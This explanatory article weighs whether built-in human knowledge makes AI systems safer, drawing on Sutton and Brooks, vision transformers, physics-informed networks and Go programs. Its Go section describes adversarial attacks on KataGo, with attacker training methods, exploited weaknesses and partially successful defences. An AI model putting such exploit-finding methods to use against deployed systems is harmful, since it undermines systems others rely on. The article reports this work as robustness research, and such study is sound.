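# Does building human knowledge into AI systems make them safer?

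## How human knowledge is built into a learned system, and what "safer" would mean

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. The people who build such programs usually know a good deal about the task already. An engineer who wants a program to predict the flow of water, for example, knows that water does not vanish from a sealed pipe, and can either let the program learn this from measurements or build it in explicitly. In *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues survey the explicit approach, which they define as learning from two separate sources, data and prior knowledge. Weather forecasters have done this since the 1950s by combining physical models with observations, and by the 1990s computer scientists were translating written rules into the connections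 of neural networks.

Builders put human knowledge into AI systems partly because data can be scarce, and partly because a system trained on data alone may produce outputs that violate a law of nature or a safety rule that everyone involved takes for granted. Whether built-in knowledge makes a system safer is disputed, in part because many of the strongest AI systems contain less of it than the systems they replaced.

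### Learning by reducing a loss

Suppose a program must predict the path of a thrown ball. It receives the ball's position in the first few video frames and outputs the ball's height at each later moment. A neural network does this using a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

Training requires recordings of real throws. For each recording the training program computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions fell from the truth. A common choice adds up the squared errors:

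loss = Σ (predicted height − measured height)²

The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower this number. It then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process many thousands of times.

This procedure includes no law of gravity, but with enough varied throws, the network's predictions come to follow parabolas because parabolas fit the recordings. If every recording shows a gentle throw in a gymnasium, though, the loss doesn't constrain the network's predictions for a hard throw outdoors. Researchers call this difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift, and much of the safety case for built-in knowledge depends on it.

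### Five places where knowledge can enter

A physics student knows the path in advance. Without air resistance, a ball released at height h₀ with upward speed v₀ has, after t seconds, the height

h(t) = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A builder can put this equation into the **training data** by simulating throws and training on them. *Visual Physics* (2019) describes a network trained on simulated tosses and tested on real videos of a person throwing a ball, with varying spin and uncontrolled air resistance. Two of the network's internal quantities tracked the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity, as the equation requires. The knowledge arrives only as further examples, however, and once training ends nothing stops such a network from predicting an impossible path.

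The equation can also go into the **loss**, as a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (violation of the equation)

The builder chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes a violation relative to an ordinary error. This is a soft constraint, meaning that training discourages violations but does not prevent them. As von Rueden and colleagues point out, the penalty needs no measured heights, so a network can learn from it without labels. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, used no labels at all. They filmed 65 throws with a laptop webcam and trained a network on five consecutive frames at a time. The loss was the distance between the network's five heights and the nearest parabola with the curvature that gravity produces. On new images, the predictions had a correlation of 90.1% with heights measured by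 hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on the measurements and 12.1% for random output.

Their next experiment showed the weakness of the method. The network had to locate a man walking across the frame, and the built-in knowledge was that he moved at constant velocity. A network can satisfy this constraint without using the image by outputting the same number for every frame, since zero is a constant velocity. Stewart and Ermon found that training always ended in this solution unless they added one term that rewarded spread-out answers and another that kept the answers within a range. With both terms, the correlation reached 95.4%. The free-fall experiment did not have this problem, because a constant output does not fit the parabola that gravity produces. The built-in knowledge can also be wrong. The free-fall equation printed in their paper lacks the factor of one half, so a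 network that obeyed it exactly would report every height at twice its true scale, and a correlation score would not reveal the error because it ignores scale.

A builder who wants a stronger constraint than a penalty can change the **architecture**. The network can output only the release height and the upward speed, while a fixed piece of code computes the path from the equation. Every prediction is then a parabola, whatever the weights. This is a hard constraint, meaning that the system's design makes it impossible to violate. A more general technique adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output to a permitted one. The projection layer in *Pinet* (2025) guarantees that the output lies in the permitted set if that set can be described in terms of convex shapes (roughly, shapes without dents or holes). Many physical conditions do not fit that description. If the ball's energy must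 stay exactly what it was at release, for example, the condition includes the squared speed, which makes the permitted set curved. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a method that repeatedly measures the violation, approximates the curved condition by a straight one near the current output, and takes a cautious step towards compliance. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks towards zero under certain regularity conditions. A hard constraint of this kind can therefore still be violated slightly, but the violation can be made as small as one likes if the assumptions hold. This is still a much stronger guarantee than a penalty offers, because soft constraints, as Goertzen and colleagues note, generally cannot guarantee compliance in use, particularly for inputs outside the training distribution.

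A hard constraint holds a system to its builder's knowledge, even where that knowledge is incomplete. A network that can only output parabolas, for example, will mispredict the path of a shuttlecock. Builders can avoid this by using the equations only during training. In *Towards Learning Monocular 3D Object Localization From 2D Labels* (2023), a fixed module solves the equations of motion to predict where a ball will be in later frames, and those predictions train a network to locate the ball in single images. The trained network also works where physics cannot precisely describe the motion, but nothing forces its outputs to obey the equations. A network's architecture can also favour some solutions without ruling out the rest, which researchers call an inductive bias.

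Developers can add knowledge as a **reasoning layer** on top of the network. The network outputs concepts such as "ball in flight" or "ball touching the ground", and hand-written rules use them to calculate the ball's motion. If the ball is in flight, the rules apply gravity; if it touches the ground, they reverse its vertical speed and reduce it. Such systems are called neurosymbolic AI. The rules always apply to the concepts the network outputs, but how accurately those concepts describe the ball depends on the network's training.

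Finally, the knowledge can stay outside the learned system as an **external check**. A separate program inspects each predicted path, rejects any that passes through the floor, and substitutes a textbook calculation. Von Rueden and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the check discards predictions that conflict with known constraints or marks them as suspicious. The check doesn't depend on how the network arrived at its answer, so the builder can replace the network with a larger one and keep the check. However, it catches only violations of the rules someone thought to include, and it needs an acceptable fallback when it rejects a prediction.

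### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

The best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The essay draws on seventy years of AI research, and its argument has four premises.

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Within the span of one research project the available computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge is the natural way to improve a system, and it works.
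3. Over a longer period the benefit levels off, and the added knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs then come from methods that can absorb almost any amount of computation, chiefly search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for making discoveries, and none of what people have already discovered. He names space, objects and symmetries among the things to leave out.

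Sutton's evidence is mostly historical. In chess, a program based on deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs such as AlphaGo Zero that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. These cases are fairly good evidence that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. Sutton relies more on reasoning for the claim that such knowledge holds progress back. He argues that it complicates a method and that time spent encoding it is time not spent on computation, though he concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to".

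Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), arguing that human knowledge had moved to places Sutton was not counting. People design the network and the training regime, and they assemble millions of images with labels that encode what the system should learn. Brooks considers this as much a way of building in knowledge as writing it down directly. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising images, whose front end people designed so that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. He also describes a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. He argues that no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red, whereas the network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour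 from the pixels. Brooks wants the comparison to include the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human labour.

Sutton and Brooks disagree more about how to count the human contribution than about the facts. Sutton himself mentions convolution, as part of the little human knowledge that vision researchers kept. Brooks describes designers conveying through labels what they used to write into the program as rules. He does not draw the consequence for safety, which is that the system now tends to follow such a rule but is not guaranteed to.

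Later evidence partly supports both Brooks and Sutton. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Human design therefore mattered more as scale increased, as Brooks would expect. But the transformer is a general-purpose design with no built-in grammar, the kind Sutton recommends. Sutton has since taken his view further. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

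### The vision transformer and the crossing lines

Convolution soon became a test of the argument. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position. This design builds in the knowledge that nearby pixels are related and that a cat looks the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has very little of this knowledge built in. It cuts the image into square patches, lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on, and has to learn during training which patches are neighbours.

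On ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both kinds on random portions of a Google collection of 303 million images. A vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network requiring similar computation when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. On the full collection, it matched the convolutional network's performance with a quarter to a half of the computation. Hybrids with a convolutional front end slightly outperformed vision transformers when little computation was used, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. The transformers had also learned some of the spatial structure that is built into convolutional networks. Their internal codes for patch position were organized by row and column, and some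 units in the early layers attended only to close surroundings, much as a convolution does.

Later work has confirmed only part of this picture. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) suspected that convolutional networks had lost because nobody had trained them with comparable resources. They trained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, matching vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. They saw this as support for the bitter lesson, since data and computation mattered more than architecture. But the result also counts against the stronger part of Sutton's third premise, that built-in knowledge eventually holds systems back, because convolution no longer helped at that scale but did no harm either.

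Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same convergence across more than 600 vision models. They measured how well a model's internal activity predicts brain recordings, rather than task accuracy. A network modelled on biology scored well after minimal training. With more training, vision transformers caught up and could overtake it.

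Convolutional networks, the older design, have kept more of their value where data are scarce. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that a convolutional network outperformed a vision transformer on chest X-rays in five of six pairings when only a small share of the weights could be adjusted. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found that a convolutional network was the best single pretrained model for microscope images of cells, but how much its built-in bias contributed depended on the training each model had received. The older design loses its advantage once there is enough data, which some fields may not have for a long time.

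### What would count as safer

Sutton judges methods by how well they perform as computation grows, but the method that performs best can still be more dangerous to deploy. A braking system that scores slightly higher on average but fails in unforeseeable ways may be a worse purchase than a lower-scoring one that provably keeps a safe distance. A February 2026 Econlib essay on Sutton's argument describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but leaves surprising errors in place. Performance still matters to safety, because a more accurate predictor makes fewer dangerous mistakes and a constraint that reduces accuracy gives the system's owner a reason to remove it.

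Whether a system is "safer" depends mostly on four questions. The first is whether the constraint holds. This may be provable for a hard constraint, but for a soft one somebody has to count violations. Even then, the network in the walking man example satisfied its constraint exactly and still ignored him.

Built-in structure can help a great deal under distribution shift. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) tests a network that infers logical rules from examples, on problems with up to 85 times as many elements as any in training. Accuracy stayed stable when the symmetries of the problem were built in, but fell towards chance without them. The problems grew in size while the rules stayed equally complex, and the symmetries were well suited to that kind of shift. Similarly, building a parabola into the ball model would help it predict faster throws, but would not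 help it handle a gust of wind.

One meaning of "safer" is that people can inspect the system more easily. If a model outputs a release height and a speed, an engineer can check both with a tape measure and a radar gun. Adding human knowledge does not automatically make a system easier to inspect. Putting an equation in the loss leaves the finished network as opaque as before, and *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) observes that the usual classification of methods for building in knowledge treats interpretability as a side effect.

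The advantage can disappear with scaling, that is, growth in data, model size and computation. Larger models may learn the same regularity without having it built in, as the vision transformers did with rows and columns. Builders may also remove the constraint because they find that it reduces performance.

Some people expect built-in knowledge to bring lasting safety. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues this most directly, on the grounds that scaling laws describe performance on a fixed distribution, and that when conditions shift, simple methods that encode domain knowledge beat raw computation. On this view, no amount of past data is enough for the situations that matter most for safety. Others extend Sutton's pattern from performance to safety. They expect constraints to help only temporarily, because competitors will drop them once the constraints slow a system down, and because more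 powerful training will satisfy them in ways nobody intended.

Others think the answer depends on where the knowledge is placed and what it is about. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) recommends building in structure where the mathematics of a task is known, but suggests that any single built-in structure is unlikely to suffice for natural language. An external check might also outlast a constraint inside the network, since it leaves the network free to grow. This answer is the easiest to agree with and to maintain whatever happens, so it is useful only if it specifies in advance which kinds of knowledge, in which places, will last.

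## Go programs: human knowledge removed, and a weakness that remained

Go is one of Sutton's main examples, because Go programs grew stronger as developers removed human knowledge from them. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

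### From human games to self-play

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. In 2019 MuZero played at a superhuman level without having the rules available when planning ahead, using a model it had learned of how a game continues.

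AlphaGo had learned by imitating the games of stronger human players. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu, who created the open-source program KataGo, explains what replaced those games. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a list of plausible moves and each player's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and explores the best replies further. The network plays better with the search than alone, so the program plays many games against itself using both, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network makes the next round of search better, and the cycle repeats.

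Wu says that DeepMind deliberately left out Go-specific improvements to keep the research simple, and that this left many easy gains for others. He put some Go knowledge back in KataGo. The original design was purely convolutional, so information needed many layers to cross the board, and Wu added a way to combine information from the whole board in a single layer. He also gave the network hand-coded inputs. One is about the ladder, a zigzag chase that often runs across the entire board and is among the first tactics a beginner learns. Networks judge ladders poorly because the outcome can depend on a stone in the opposite corner, so KataGo uses separate code to work out the answer. It also uses separate code to count liberties.

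In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report that KataGo's changes, some specific to Go and some general, made it several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, and that the ladder code solved the ladder problem.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an attacker program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in these games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network but not seeing its weights. Since a random player would lose every game and learn little, the researchers first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger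 ones as its win rate rose.

The first result relied on what was almost a technicality in scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker found positions in which KataGo passed while behind under the scoring rules for computer play. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues responded by adding a hard constraint to KataGo's code that let it pass only when every remaining legal move lay inside territory it could not lose. The passing attack then lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some positions whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, and the rule forced KataGo to play. Another attacker learned to set up such positions, and KataGo lost because it followed the rule. This attacker consistently beat the constrained version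 but lost to the unconstrained one.

Training a new attacker against the constrained version produced a more serious exploit, which also worked with the constraint removed. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, although Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

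The attacker plays Go poorly. It loses to amateurs and earned only a beginner's rank on a public server. It beats KataGo by provoking one mistake, and people can learn to do the same. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on that server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) identifies him as Kellin Pelrine, an amateur.

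### Why large loops are misjudged

In a typical game, the attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a large loop. The attacker slowly encircles the loop and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. According to Wang and colleagues, someone who has played for a few months might find the move that saves the loop.

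Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. A network can count a group's liberties this way by adding the liberties at each stone to the total from one side and passing the sum along. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a group close to capture appears safe. A programmer would avoid the error by keeping a list of the points already counted. The network would have to learn something equivalent, and Wu estimates that large loops in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to make it worth learning.

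Wu was over 70% confident that this was roughly right. He found that editing a position to break the loop removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues also changed a stone or two to break the loop, and saw large differences in a few parts of one late layer of the network. So people could partly trace the fault inside the system, but only after they knew from the attack what to look for. In the later Go Magic interview, Wu is more cautious and says nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

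### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. Go programs are in one respect easier to defend than image classifiers, because an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel.

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing dangerous loops, many of which he had prepared by hand. This put human knowledge into the training data. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 version. One of their attackers won 65% of games with a differently shaped loop. Another won 91% without a loop, against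 a KataGo using less search. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. The network had trained under this rule and received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, and the attacks' win rates fell to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues trained another loop attacker with 9% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, and 56% when it searched 65,536.

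**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo reliably beat the attackers it had already met. But the final attacker still won 42% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. It also weakened ordinary play, with the original KataGo winning 66% of its games against the hardened version.

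If convolution caused the flaw, a vision transformer might not have it. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it could beat professionals, though it was weaker than KataGo. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it. After further training, the attacker won 78%, even when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move.

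That result rules out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that it and its opponent misjudge in the same way. They note that a much deeper transformer might still do better. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026 because they are generally much stronger for the same computation. But greater strength alone is weak evidence of safety here, because KataGo was already far above human level when it lost.

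### Would human knowledge have prevented the flaw?

Keeping human games would probably not have protected DeepMind's later Go programs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of human games as a remedy. A convolutional network was trained on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The network then played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions that already contained a loop, and lost 70% of them. Human games probably contain too few examples of such loops. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and is then a news item.

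A second network, trained on the same human games but with some transformer layers mixed in, lost only 24%. The improvement came from the change in architecture, since the human knowledge was the same in both. The improved network may still be vulnerable to a new attacker, because Ju and colleagues did not train one against it, and the experiments on KataGo show that a fixed attacker is easier to defend against than one trained against the new defense.

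KataGo's hand-coded features did not prevent the flaw either. They also did not cause it, since programs closer to DeepMind's plain design share it. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These low rates don't show that programs with fewer features are safer, because the attacker had learned to exploit KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict its new opponents' moves. When Wu manually tested both programs on loop positions, they misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. Human players have since beaten both programs with the same strategy.

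KataGo's liberty counter shows why the form of the knowledge matters. The count is an input, and training determines how much the network relies on it. The network's evaluation of a group can therefore contradict the count, just as KataGo gave away two stones despite an input marking forbidden moves.

A programmer could write a separate test for endangered loops and let it overrule the network. A short program can correctly count the liberties of a group of any shape, so the test would catch a loop that the opponent was about to capture, but often too late to save it. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo searching ten million positions per move, and found that the last chance to save the group came on average about eight moves before the capture. A useful test would have to recognise the danger while the group still had liberties to spare.

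That requires working out who wins the race to capture, which depends on much more than the number of liberties. The other factors Wu lists are shared liberties, the size of enclosed spaces, repeated captures of single stones, and fights among three or four groups at once. Ladders are easier to hand-code because each side has practically only one move at every step, so a program can follow the chase to its end. A test for loops would need a search, and a search that relies on the network inherits the network's mistakes. In each of five games that KataGo had lost, Wang and colleagues had it search a billion positions at the last point where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

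Even a perfect test for loops would not have stopped the two-stone trick, and a hand-written override can create new ways to lose, as the rule about passing did. Someone would also have had to know that the test was needed. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited large loops until their team trained a program to search for weaknesses.

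## Physics-informed neural networks: equations in the training loss

The knowledge that might have protected KataGo is hard to write down, but in much of physics people did this long ago. The laws for flowing water, spreading heat and vibrating strings are partial differential equations, which relate how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. Researchers train a physics-informed neural network by adding a penalty to the loss for violating such an equation, which makes the equation a soft constraint.

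The idea dates from the 1990s, as Basir (2022) recounts in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis revived it under its current name in 2019. By 2025 their paper had 14,000 citations, according to the physicist Nick McGreivy in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*.

### A loss for a moving wave

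Suppose dye drifts round a ring-shaped channel at a constant speed β. Let u(x,t) be the concentration at position x and time t, measured relative to the average. The equation is

u_t + βu_x = 0

where u_t is the rate at which the concentration changes at a fixed spot and u_x is the slope of the dye pattern along the channel. The concentration at a spot changes only because the pattern slides past it. If the pattern starts as u(x,0) = sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted by the distance βt. Researchers often use this equation as a test because they know the answer.

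The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û(x,t). Since the network is a formula, software can calculate its exact rates of change û_t and û_x at any point. The sum û_t + βû_x is the residual, which is zero wherever the network obeys the equation. The loss adds up four errors:

loss = average of (û − measured value)² over any measurements
  + average of (û(x,0) − sin x)² over points at the start
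  + average of (û(0,t) − û(2π,t))² over times at the seam of the ring
  + λ × average of (û_t + βû_x)² over sampled points in the interior

*On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) covers this general form, in which a builder can leave out terms. Without measurements, the network has to find the solution from only the equation, the starting pattern and the boundary. Researchers call this a forward problem, which conventional simulation software also solves. The trained network represents one solution, so changing β or the starting pattern usually requires retraining.

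### A wrong solution with zero loss

A network can reduce this loss to zero without solving the equation. For example, its output could equal sin x at t = 0, drop steeply to zero by t = 0.001 and stay there, as if all the variation in the dye had disappeared almost at once. The starting pattern is correct, and the values at the two ends of the channel match. From t = 0.001 onwards, both rates of change are zero, so the residual is zero too. The function violates the equation only between t = 0 and t = 0.001.

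The loss includes the residual only at the sampled points. If a program draws 1,000 points at random from times between 0 and 1, each point has a 0.999 probability of missing the layer, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the loss is zero even though the solution is wrong almost everywhere. If the fall is a straight line, the squared residual averaged over the entire domain would be about 500.

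Sampling 10,000 points reduces the chance of missing this layer to about 0.005%, but a layer one tenth as thick brings the chance back to 37%. If the program draws its points once and keeps them, a thin enough layer will always fit between t = 0 and the earliest sampled time. Drawing new points at every training step would eventually place one inside a layer of any fixed thickness.

The constant output in Stewart and Ermon's walking-man experiment satisfied its constraint everywhere. Here the constraint would rule out the wrong answer if it were applied everywhere, but training checks it at only a finite number of points. Doumèche and colleagues show that standard training can overfit in this way, using two examples with networks whose slopes grow without limit. Because steep slopes require large weights, they add a penalty on the size of the weights. They prove that this prevents the overfitting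 if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the number of points grows. To guarantee that the network approaches the true solution, they add a further penalty on its derivatives, and they prove this result only for linear equations. The proofs also assume that training finds the lowest loss, which it often fails to do.

### Errors on faster waves

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks on this same wave. They used four layers of 50 units, tried a wide range of training settings, and averaged at least ten runs for each case. The networks found the solution when β was small, but as β grew, they matched the wave only near the start. The researchers also tried what they call curriculum training, in which a network first learns the solution for a low β, then starts from those weights to learn the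 solution for a higher one.

| Speed β | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

At β = 40, ordinary training did little better than a network that outputs zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. The curriculum results show that the network was large enough to represent the wave and that the training caused the failure.

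Krishnapriyan and colleagues looked for the cause by shifting a trained network's weights in two directions and plotting the loss at each step. At β = 1 the surface was smooth. At higher β it became irregular, and training appeared to stop at a local minimum where the loss was still high. Reducing λ, which sets how much the equation counts in the loss, made the surface smoother, but then the solutions no longer satisfied the equation. Tuning λ changed the error but did not fix the problem.

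The other remedy divides time into short segments. The network learns the solution for one segment, and its prediction at the end of that segment becomes the starting pattern for the next. On an equation for a substance that spreads and reacts at the same time, this reduced the error from 93% to about 2% with the same total number of sampled points. Conventional solvers also advance step by step through time. Both remedies therefore add human knowledge missing from the original loss, about which problems are easier and about the order in which events happen.

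Basir compared training a network on an equation with training it on the equation's solution. In the test problem, the solution drops from 0.5 to −0.5 within roughly a millionth of the domain and is flat from there on. A network learned this solution when trained on the correct values at 2,048 points, but failed when trained on the equation at the same kind of points. A variant designed to strictly enforce the boundary conditions met them but still got the interior wrong. Basir attributes the failures to differentiating the network's output, which is nearly random early in training. Differentiation amplifies the noise, which then guides the changes to the weights.

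The spacing of the points may also have contributed. Any constant satisfies Basir's equation, so a function can be flat at the wrong level, jump between sampled points at both ends, and still have zero loss. The labelled values rule this out because they fix the level at those points.

Basir also points out that λ is hard to tune in practice. Developers usually tune such settings on examples with known answers, but someone who needs to solve an equation has no such examples for it.

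### Numerical precision or overfitting

Two recent studies reject the idea that training gets trapped behind a barrier in the loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute the failure to the number format. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The standard training method for these networks stops once its steps change the weights by less than 0.0000001. Near 1, a 32-bit number cannot represent a difference that small, so the program stops before training has converged.

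Xu and colleagues trained networks on the wave at β = 50. With 32-bit numbers, training failed from all 2,000 random starting points. With 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen digits, the average relative error fell from 69% to 0.6% with no other change. They also took a network that had already failed and continued training it with 64-bit numbers. The error fell steeply while the loss declined slightly further, and the loss did not have to rise on the way, which is good evidence against a loss barrier in this case.

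Their networks had three layers of 512 units, many times more weights than those of Krishnapriyan and colleagues, and still failed at 32 bits. Two newer architectures that had appeared to solve the problem also failed when Xu and colleagues slightly reduced the precision. Even successful runs went through a phase when the loss was near zero but the error was still large. Anyone who watched only the loss could have stopped training there and accepted a wrong solution.

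Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, measured the residual at the sampled points and between them. In the failed networks, the residual dipped sharply at the sampled points and was large in between. The researchers also computed the loss at 10,000 random points not used for training. In the failed networks, this test loss stayed high while the training loss fell, as one would expect if the networks had fitted the sampled points without solving the equation.

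Andersen and Matsubara then tested whether 64-bit numbers were enough. On an equation for a vibrating string, they reduced the grid from the 101 by 101 points that Xu and colleagues had used to 12 by 12, and the 64-bit network failed. It succeeded on the same grid when they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, which discourages a network from lowering the residual at a point while leaving it high nearby. On the moving wave, 32-bit networks succeeded with either this penalty or an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. A 64-bit network with the slope penalty had an average error of about 0.0005% on the moving wave with 800 points, compared with 0.6% for a 64-bit network without the penalty and with over 10,000 points.

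These results conflict with Xu and colleagues' claim that precision is the core cause of the failures. Higher precision was not enough on a sparse grid, and it was unnecessary with a suitable penalty. But the results do not overturn the dense-grid experiment, where higher precision alone fixed the failure. Both problems probably occur. On a dense grid, few wrong functions satisfy the equation at every point, so the main difficulty is training until the loss is low enough. On a sparse grid, many wrong functions do, and better training can still lead to one of them. Andersen and Matsubara accept part of this explanation. On the Allen-Cahn equation, a standard test with sharp fronts, the training and test losses stalled together at 32 bits, and using 64-bit numbers fixed the problem.

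They describe overfitting as a previously undiagnosed cause, although Doumèche and colleagues had shown in 2023 that it could happen and proposed a penalty against it. The slope penalty also leaves the thin-layer loophole open in principle, because the residual is zero and flat at every sampled point outside the layer, so the penalty there is zero too. A penalty on large weights, however, discourages such a layer.

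Engineers can inspect a finished network by computing its test loss, which doesn't require knowing the solution. The network itself stays opaque, but they can use the equation to check its output at as many new points as they like. Of 10,000 new random points, about ten would fall inside a layer of thickness 0.001, where the residual is huge.

### Comparison with conventional solvers

Conventional solvers use the same human knowledge differently. A programmer divides space into small cells and derives from the equation a rule for updating each cell. These solvers also make errors, but mathematicians have studied those errors for decades, and users can usually reduce them by making the cells smaller.

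McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined how fairly researchers had compared machine learning with these solvers. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to beat a standard method at solving fluid-related equations, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, less accurate network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although the solver could have run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver.

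McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the conventional method did better in seven. In one of the other three, a widely cited thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold.

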